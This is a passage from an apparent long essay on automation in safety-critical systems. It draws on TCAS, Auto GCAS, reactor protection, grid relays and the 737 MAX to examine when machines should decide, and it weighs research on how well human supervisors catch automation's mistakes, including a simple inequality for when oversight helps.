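BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS calls "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
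| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then says the other aircraft is to the right. It is to the left |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller is listening to the Airbus and does not hear it |
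| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to obey the controller. Their flight manual described air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding collisions, although elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the world's aviation rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". In 1997 ICAO had sent governments training guidance under which pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions, but its main rules did not make this clear. The crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

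In a EUROCONTROL simulation, the aircraft passed safely when both crews followed their first TCAS advisories. BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. So either the controller or TCAS could probably have prevented the collision if the other had given no instruction. The accident most clearly supports having one authority in the last half-minute, but showing that this authority should be the machine takes a further argument.

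That argument is about who had better information. TCAS updated its calculation every second, while the controller's screen refreshed every twelve. The controller could not see the advice the two TCAS units had coordinated, so he could not know that he was contradicting it. The Tupolev's crew were no better informed, even though the commander could see the other aircraft. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. BFU wrote that giving the pilot the final decision is right in principle, but that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

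TCAS could reverse its advisories when a crew went the wrong way, but not while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as these two were. Engineers had already developed a change to the logic that would have produced a reversal, and probably enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The next version of TCAS allowed more reversals. It was also a response to a near miss over Japan in 2001, in which pilots had likewise manoeuvred against an advisory.

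### Giving the advisory priority

Three months after the collision, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. ICAO adopted wording that requires this, and that also requires pilots to respond immediately and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The same duties are now law in many countries, including the UK, where they appear in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

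Pilots need not follow an advisory, however, if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or ground proximity also take precedence over an advisory. The crew still have to recognise these cases, fly the manoeuvre and tell the controller.

This arrangement doesn't fit neatly on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. TCAS suggests one option and leaves the flying to the pilot, which looks like level 4, but the pilot has very little freedom to decline. Someone who considered only who was flying would call it a human decision.

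EUROCONTROL (2007) described an encounter in which the rule worked. The controller told one airliner to descend and the other to climb, while TCAS issued each the opposite instruction. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, and the controller gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 miles apart.

Many crews do not do so well. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's radar study of nine million flight hours, classed only 38% of advisories as followed. Pilots ignored or flew against 58%. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Some pilots were only slow to respond, because the results were much better twelve seconds after the advisory, but even then pilots were flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

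Pilots report following advisories more often than radar data show. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that 15% of advisories had not been followed, mainly because the crew could see the other aircraft. That is understandable on a clear day, but ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory. Pilots may not notice or remember a late or weak response, which would explain part of the gap between the survey and the radar data.

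Given these figures, the two possible remedies are more practice for pilots or less reliance on them. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, or guides a pilot flying by hand. Where airlines use it with the autopilot on, the machine chooses and carries out the manoeuvre, and the pilot's job is to watch.

### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. Pilots lose track of their height during hard manoeuvres, or black out. Warnings had not solved the problem, since an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

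Auto GCAS, which AFRL developed with Lockheed Martin, uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and continuously predicts the aircraft's path. According to AFRL, it starts a recovery at the last instant that would still avoid the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up without needing the pilot's approval, though the pilot can override it.

Timing was probably the hardest part of the design. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early would spoil their attacks and tempt them to switch it off. The developers therefore made "do no harm" their first goal, "do not impede" the pilot their second, and avoiding collisions their third. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units.

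The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This count is uncertain because some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. There is little such doubt about the case in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016), where cockpit video shows the system pulling the aircraft out of a dive. The pilot was unconscious, so a rule requiring a human to approve the manoeuvre could not have helped him.

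### Reactors and power lines

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures quantities such as power, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts down the reactor if one of them crosses a limit. In a typical pressurised water reactor, four separate channels measure each quantity, and a shutdown requires at least two of them to show that it has crossed the limit. One broken sensor therefore neither causes a shutdown nor prevents one. To shut down the reactor, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds.

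Operators can shut down the reactor too, but designers do not count on them to do it in time. German and British designers have long followed a thirty-minute rule, under which the plant must get through the first half-hour of any accident it is designed to withstand without help from the operators. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends this to 72 hours for some accidents. Operators may still act during that period, but safety must not depend on their making a quick and correct diagnosis just after dozens of alarms have sounded.

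The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shows why designers might want to prevent operators from overriding some automatic safety systems. In March 1979 the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of a fault, and emergency pumps started by themselves about two minutes later. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the pumps. About half the core melted. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But human judgment also helped stop the leak, when a supervisor who arrived later worked out that the valve was open and had it closed off.

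People have even less say in the decision on power grids. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a device called a protective relay has to detect the fault and open the circuit breakers, usually within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve or veto. Otherwise the current may wreck equipment and make generators fall out of sync. One common type of relay divides voltage by current, because a sudden fall in the result normally means a short circuit nearby.

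A protective relay can disconnect a line that has no fault. On 14 August 2003, after several lines in Ohio had failed, the Sammis–Star line was carrying far more power than usual at low voltage. A backup relay registered this combination as a distant fault and disconnected the line. American and Canadian investigators concluded that the failure began to spread uncontrollably at that point. About 50 million people lost power. Regulators responded by requiring relay settings that tolerate heavier loads, but they kept the decision to disconnect automatic.

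### The Boeing 737 MAX

A fast, automatic safety function can also be disastrous. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

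The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off, MCAS, which Boeing had not described in the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down. The captain countered it with the switches on his control column, but a few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. He countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

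The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and flew on to Jakarta.

After the first crash, Boeing told pilots to do the same. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power to get help from the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

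MCAS therefore relied on pilots as a safeguard. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that they would recognise a wrong activation and respond within about four seconds. In both crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once, most of them caused by the same bad sensor, and had no indication of which one mattered.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. The software now acts once for each event and never moves the tail so far that the pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the column.

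### What separates the successes from the failure

| System | When it acts | Check on the measurement | Likely cost of acting needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Two aircraft are about to meet | Each aircraft's unit calculates separately, but relies on the altitude the other reports | A climb or descent of a few hundred feet |
| Auto GCAS | The predicted path hits the ground and there is no time left | GPS position compared with a terrain map | A sudden pull-up |
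| Reactor shutdown | A measurement crosses a limit | Two of four channels must agree | Lost electricity |
| Protective relay | Voltage and current look like a short circuit | Main and backup relays | One line lost, which can be serious in a strained grid |
| MCAS, original version | The nose seems too high | None | Repeated dives |

A narrow task and a clear criterion make the other systems possible. Engineers can simulate millions of encounters between two aircraft because success is easy to define, but no comparable test exists for managing a sector of airspace well. These two conditions are not enough to make a system safe, since MCAS met both.

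The bigger differences between MCAS and TCAS are in their sensing and in what happens after a mistake. The original MCAS could not distinguish a faulty sensor reading from a dangerous angle, and each wrong activation made the next few seconds harder to survive. BFU noted that an airliner carries only one TCAS unit and may fly for up to ten days with it broken. This is tolerable because a broken unit leaves the pilots no worse off than having none, whereas MCAS, when given a false reading, flew the aircraft towards the ground.

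False activations can also reduce people's trust in a system. They kept the collision-avoidance devices of the 1970s from entering service. Pilots still get many TCAS advisories during normal, safe flying, which may be one reason they follow so few of them properly. A relay or a reactor can act whether or not anyone trusts it, so its designers can accept a few more needless activations.

Five cases are not many, and four of them are systems that engineers kept because they worked, after years of corrections. The conditions in the table are better used as questions about the next proposal than as a guarantee. Even so, the successes are hard to reconcile with any rule that people must make, or be able to override, every decision on which lives depend. Moor used imaginary cars to argue against the maxim that humans must always be able to override a computer, but for about a century, real protective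 relays have made decisions too quickly for anyone to override.

The cases in the table are weaker evidence about a controller's ordinary work, which allows more time and has no single clear criterion. People also still made part of the decisions in the table. They chose the 35 seconds, the pressure limits and the relay settings in advance, with time to argue about them. When a grid runs short of power, for example, relays cut off whole districts before any operator could act, but planners have already decided which districts lose power first.

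## Do human supervisors catch automation's mistakes?

Boeing expected pilots to recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within about four seconds. Most rules that keep a human in or on the loop rest on a similar expectation. Requiring a controller to approve every clearance that a program proposes, for example, prevents accidents only if the controller notices the bad clearances and doesn't replace too many good ones with worse ones. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, often with working air traffic controllers.

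### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reasons to expect that supervisors will do badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also get two new jobs, checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

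People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down readings so that they have to look at them, but Bainbridge wrote that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

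"Ironies of Automation" called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible", which seems too strong. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that, so their attention declined but did not disappear. Even so, a supervisor who misses a quarter of automation's mistakes is a weak final safeguard.

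Supervisors may also find it hard to tell whether a decision is a mistake. Designers often use a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as fast as it makes them. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether a decision looked acceptable. A controller might see that a plan from Falcon, one of Project Bluebird's agents, was unusual, but would have to redo the calculation to find out whether it was worse than their own.

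Bainbridge proposed that a computer under human supervision should use methods and speeds that the operator can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Hawk's rules come closer to this than Falcon's search does. Supervision can therefore reduce performance even when nothing goes wrong, because it may rule out the best program.

Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching a machine, an expert may control it no better than a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

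Operators also rely on a mental picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A controller taking over from a program might have two or three minutes before the first conflict.

She worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills people had learned by running them manually, which later generations would lack. Recent evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can lose skills within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22% of the patients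 they examined without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

Bainbridge saw a role for both operators and automation. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted it to happen automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and she thought nobody should build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where failures develop more slowly but the system cannot simply shut down, like an aircraft in flight, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator. The most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators would get the least practice at work.

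### Watching traffic instead of controlling it

Much of Bainbridge's case was argument rather than measurement, but later researchers tested parts of it on air traffic controllers. In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, used a simulation with 18 controllers to compare those who kept aircraft apart with those who only watched pilots do so, as under free flight.

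*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarizes the experiment, in which each controller worked with an average of 11 aircraft in some runs and 17 in others. In the active runs, controllers looked for conflicts and resolved them by issuing clearances. In the passive runs, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict. To make the two kinds of run equally hard, the researchers reused the same traffic with different call signs and a rotated map.

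With 11 aircraft, air traffic controllers noticed conflicts as quickly when they were only monitoring as when they were in control. With 17, they noticed conflicts almost two minutes later when only monitoring. If two airliners were flying head-on from 40 miles apart, that delay would take up most of the time before they met.

However, monitoring did not make controllers miss significantly more conflicts. The amount of traffic mattered much more, as controllers missed about 15% of potential conflicts in the lighter traffic and 65% in the heavier traffic. The unfamiliar airspace, in which aircraft did not follow the usual routes, probably contributed to these high rates. The controllers were also watching pilots rather than a program, and people might watch a program more or less closely.

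An older experiment found the opposite. In *Detection by Pilots of System Failures During Instrument Landings* (1977), Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots could control the aircraft's pitch by hand while the autopilot handled its sideways movement, or the other way round. They took longer to notice faults in whatever they were controlling by hand, and those were the only faults they missed.

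One possible reason is that a pilot flying by hand may mistake the effects of a fault for their own clumsy flying. Watching an autopilot for the few minutes of a landing is also much easier than watching a quiet screen all night. Monitoring is therefore not always worse than doing the job, and the length of the watch and the amount of traffic probably make a large difference.

### Imperfect warnings

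Controllers may also do the job themselves with a program that warns them of conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested such a program on experienced controllers. It improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable. In a second experiment, the program was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

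*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) also found that controllers did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. Missed conflicts seemed to harm performance slightly more than false alarms, though the difference was marginal. This is plausible, because a false alarm takes some of the controller's time, whereas silence may lead the controller to think there is nothing to look for.

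Even a conflict detection tool that works correctly can draw controllers' attention away from other aircraft. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft had lost separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 although the tool was working as designed. They tracked controllers' eye movements and suggested that examining the tool's warnings may have left controllers less time to search for conflicts on their own.

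An imperfect aid can still improve people's performance. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), prepared for the FAA, combined results from 12 experiments to estimate how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. The estimate was 65%, but the data were so noisy that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

They then tried to apply this threshold to the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead, and found that the result depended on how they counted. The probe's accuracy was above 72% if every pair of aircraft it had rightly left unmarked counted as a correct answer, and below 39% if none did. Nearly all pairs of aircraft are in no danger of meeting, so a tool that never gave a warning could score close to 100% by the first method. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it comes with an explanation of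 which cases were counted.

### Losing track of the situation

When a machine makes the decisions, people may stop following the reasons for them. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. The program only gave advice in some conditions and made the decisions in others. Then it failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

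People who had a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The problem was worst under full automation, and a more active role reduced it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had moved from working things out to passively receiving information. The finding supports the American panel's preference for level 4, where the controller still has to do something with a suggestion, over level 6 or 7. The task was much simpler than a controller's, so the study is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a control centre.

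People with other work to do may also reasonably decide that they don't need to watch a machine that has never gone wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours come to trust them too much. Experiments have trouble reproducing this because the failure has to happen during a short session. The air traffic simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) lasted 24 minutes, and controllers spent eight with a lot of automation, eight with little, and eight with automation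 that malfunctioned. Laboratory results therefore probably overestimate how alert a supervisor would be after ten years without a failure.

### Does the trade-off hold in real control rooms?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. When the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced people's workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse and knew less about the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

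The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action. In 1998, with much less evidence, the National Research Council panel had set its limit on automation near the same point. The panel allowed a machine to suggest an action, but these results indicate that even this may do harm when the machine fails.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect applied to complex work. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had expert operators carry out realistic tasks with different amounts of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. The results did not support the predicted trade-off between performance in routine operation and after a failure.

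Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had proposed the lumberjack effect, disagreed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation), they argued that features of the simulation, the measurements and the results limited what anyone could conclude from the experiment. The main difficulty, as their title suggests, is that if more automation made little difference to anything in the experiment, including routine work, the experiment could hardly show whether the benefits of automation come with worse failures.

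Jamieson and Skraaning had argued more broadly, in an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in a control room. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from that. In 2024 they took this approach to several airline accidents and argued that automation failures in real work are more intricate than experiments usually assume. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had programmed it to.

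The disagreement is unresolved. Nuclear operators work in crews, follow written procedures and practise failures regularly, any of which might protect them from the effect. But studies with expert crews are expensive and usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough protection, because the experienced controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiments still did worse with an unreliable aid. It is reasonable to expect some trade-off in air traffic control, but not to assume that it is as large as in the 18 experiments.

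### Rejecting good advice

A supervisor can also err by rejecting a correct decision. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains that researchers call this "disuse" and call accepting incorrect advice "misuse". Rules that require human approval are usually meant to prevent misuse, but they also create opportunities for disuse.

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied why controllers accept or reject a machine's solutions. He ran experiments with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn in which controllers first resolved a set of conflicts in a simulator. Later they faced the same conflicts, disguised so they would not recognise them, and a program appeared to recommend a solution to each. Some recommendations were the controller's own earlier solutions, and others were different solutions that a colleague had chosen.

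Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they still rejected some of their own. They may have distrusted the machine, or they may not always solve the same conflict in the same way, in which case they might have rejected the same solutions from a trusted colleague. Either way, a rejection doesn't show that the machine's advice was bad.

Rejecting the program's solution isn't necessarily harmful either. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and a controller who turns an aircraft left on Monday and right on Thursday may have kept it equally safe both times. A rejection is dangerous when the controller's alternative is worse, for example because it creates a conflict with a third aircraft that the program had taken into account.

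People also tend to underestimate imperfect aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that they expect automation to be perfect, so each error they see damages their trust more than it should. This is compatible with the research on complacency, because people may trust a program too little if it makes small, visible mistakes every day and too much if it fails once in ten years.

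*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. These losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

Two of the experiments they discuss show how much the result of combining people with an AI program depends on which is better at the task. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the program 73%, and the two together 69%. The people corrected some of the program's mistakes but changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They scored 81% alone and the program scored 73%, but together they reached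 90%, apparently because the people were good at telling when to rely on the program.

The experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current AI. The general pattern, that people add most when they judge better than the program, may last longer. If it does, a fixed rule that people must approve every decision could start out useful and become harmful as programs improve.

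### When does supervision help?

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a program makes a series of decisions and a supervisor can override any of them. Four quantities determine whether the supervisor reduces the number of mistakes:

- *e* is the share of the program's decisions that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those wrong decisions that the supervisor catches and corrects in time.
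- *f* is the share of the program's correct decisions that the supervisor overrides.
- *h* is the share of those overrides that do harm.

For each decision, the supervisor removes *e* × *c* mistakes on average. The program is right with probability 1 − *e*, so the supervisor adds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* mistakes. Supervision therefore reduces the total if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

Suppose the supervisor catches half of the program's mistakes (*c* = 0.5), overrides one correct decision in 500 (*f* = 0.002), and does harm in half of those overrides (*h* = 0.5). These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. The table shows the results for two programs over 100,000 decisions.

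| | Program wrong 1% of the time | Program wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without a supervisor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes the supervisor corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Mistakes the supervisor adds | 99 | 100 |
| Mistakes with a supervisor | 599 | 150 |

The same supervisor, equally careful in both cases, reduces mistakes by about 40% with the first program and increases them by about 50% with the second, more accurate one. The supervisor has no net effect when the program is wrong about once in 500 decisions. To reduce mistakes overall with the second program, this supervisor would need to catch more than 99.9% of the program's mistakes or make fewer harmful overrides.

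The table probably overstates how well supervision works for the better program, because its figures are based on the supervisor catching half of the mistakes in both cases. Research on complacency suggests that people become less watchful as mistakes become rarer. If the supervisor caught only a tenth of the better program's mistakes, 190 would remain.

But people might also override a very reliable program less often. If *f* fell to one in 5,000 while *c* stayed at a half, supervision would help again, and about 60 mistakes would remain. Whether supervision helps depends on which of the two falls faster, and that would have to be measured for each system.

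Good measurements of how often human supervisors catch automation's mistakes are rare. In Drozdowski and Michalski's radar study, pilots ignored or flew against 58% of TCAS advisories, so people can override a machine far more often than once in 500 decisions. But many advisories occur when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway, so most of those pilots probably did no harm. An override rate is of little use without a figure for how often overriding makes things worse.

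The assumption that mistakes are equally harmful also matters a great deal. Perhaps the mistakes a controller catches would have caused collisions, while most harmful overrides only bring two aircraft to within 4 miles of each other instead of 5. If catching a mistake prevents *k* times as much harm as a harmful override causes, the left side of the inequality becomes *k* × *e* × *c*. With the better program in the table, supervision then helps if *k* is more than about 2. Supporters of human approval could reasonably argue that air traffic control meets this modest requirement.

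They could also argue that people catch the most important mistakes, perhaps because they cope better with situations nobody foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people perform as a liability, and argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without that variation. Some overrides of a correct decision may even improve on it, and those gains belong on the supervisor's side of the inequality. But supervisors may instead miss the most important mistakes, catching obvious blunders, such as a climb into restricted airspace, but not a subtle conflict eight minutes ahead.

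The inequality therefore shows that a human's ability to step in at any time isn't enough to make a system safe, because stepping in has drawbacks. Supervision may still be useful. A law may require human oversight for another reason, such as accountability, but safety may not improve as a result.

### Designing for better supervision

The quantities in the inequality depend partly on design. For example, a separate source of information can help supervisors catch more mistakes. In a recent air traffic simulation with 192 participants, a program that resolved conflicts failed once. Some participants also had a simpler program that highlighted conflicts and was still working. They noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than participants who had only the first program, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. The second program only helps if it doesn't fail at the same time as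 the first, so the two should probably not share data and predictions.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An autopilot, for example, might hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings. A program that controls traffic could likewise keep aircraft apart with more and more last-minute turns, and the controller's screen would show no conflicts until the program ran out of room to turn them. A better design would warn the controller when the number of corrections starts to rise.

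Bainbridge also mentioned a study in which a computer aid made the system perform worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A controller who works out every clearance independently before approving the program's version would catch more mistakes, but would save no effort and might handle fewer aircraft. Requiring a full check only for unusual clearances would take less time, provided the program could identify them.

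Maastricht's plan to automate only the simple flights would also avoid supervision of individual decisions altogether. Nobody would have to approve a stream of decisions that are nearly always right, and controllers would keep practising on the flights that need the most skill. According to de Rooij, raising the level of automation for every flight instead tends to leave controllers bored, out of practice and sometimes suddenly overloaded.

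Under the plan, there may be nobody watching the simple flights closely enough to catch a mistake, so the automation would have to be safe on those flights without a supervisor. Maastricht would also need a way to cope if the automation failed on all of them at once, when the controllers were already handling the difficult flights.

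## Are people needed for situations nobody foresaw?

A supervisor who misses many routine mistakes could still be worth having for a rare event that no program can handle. This is probably the strongest practical reason for reserving decisions for humans, and both IFATCA and the American panel rely on it.

### The argument from novelty

Suppose thirty things about a sector, such as the radar, a radio frequency and the wind forecast, can each be normal or abnormal. They can combine in more than a billion ways (2³⁰). Testing one combination every second would take 34 years, and the tests would still miss anything nobody had thought to include in the thirty.

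Testing a sample is also less reassuring for software than for most equipment. If a thermometer reads correctly at 10 degrees and at 12, it will almost certainly read correctly at 11. The National Research Council panel pointed out that engineers cannot reason this way about software, because a tiny difference in the input can produce a completely different result.

People can sometimes act sensibly in a situation that no procedure covers, because they know a great deal about the world outside their job and can drop a goal that no longer makes sense. For example, an controller who sees smoke coming from a radar cabinet can respond without a rule about smoke. Since nobody can predict when such a situation will arise, some people conclude that humans must keep the decisions, or at least be able to take them back at any moment.

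The argument could hold even if a program did better than controllers on every ordinary day. But people would have to handle unforeseen situations better than machines would, and be able to take over in time.

### Landing 4,500 aircraft

By 9:03 on the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. Mike McCormick, who managed New York's en-route control centre, ordered his controllers to clear the skies over the Northeast. According to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen*, officials made this decision and nearly all the others that morning without consulting their superiors. At 9:26 the FAA's national command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide.

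At 9:42 the command centre learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. *9/11/2001* quotes the official inquiry, which called the order unprecedented and praised the "great skill" with which the air traffic system handled it.

More than 4,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), and the last commercial and private flights were down by 12:16. In *ATC on 9/11*, the controllers' union, NATCA, reports 2,800 landings in the first hour.

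Officials improvised the decision because the FAA had never before shut down the country's airspace without advance planning. Most of the work that followed was familiar, though its scale was new. Someone who took part in the decision told Deseret News (2025) that controllers already knew how to identify airports, sequence arrivals and, if necessary, have aircraft dump fuel before landing.

A program designed to keep aircraft apart would have had no basis for giving Sliney's order, because nearly all the aircraft were flying normally and the decisive information came from outside the air traffic system. Somebody had to see that the system's purpose had changed from getting people to their destinations to getting them on the ground.

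This is good evidence that people should decide what the system is for, but weaker evidence that they should issue individual clearances. Once a person had given the order, a program that could sequence arrivals might have carried out much of it.

People also coped badly with other new problems that morning. The official hijacking procedures assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission's staff judged the procedures "unsuited in every respect" to what followed. Controllers and air defence officers had to improvise, and no fighter intercepted any of the four hijacked aircraft.

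The weather may also have helped the landings. Dwyre cites an FAA summary that describes the day as "severe clear". A line of thunderstorms would have closed some of the nearest airports and made the order much harder to carry out.

### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

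The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and found that the airline had trained its pilots for a related emergency but not for this one (*Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, 2010). In the simulator, both engines failed at 25,000 feet and at least one always restarted, so pilots never practised landing without power. They learned about landing on water only in the classroom, from a checklist that assumed one engine was still running.

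The checklist for losing both engines was three pages long, and Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. The crew had time for about a third of it. They never reached the instruction to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, but Sullenberger had started it about ten seconds after the birds struck. This kept the main electrical supply running, which preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling.

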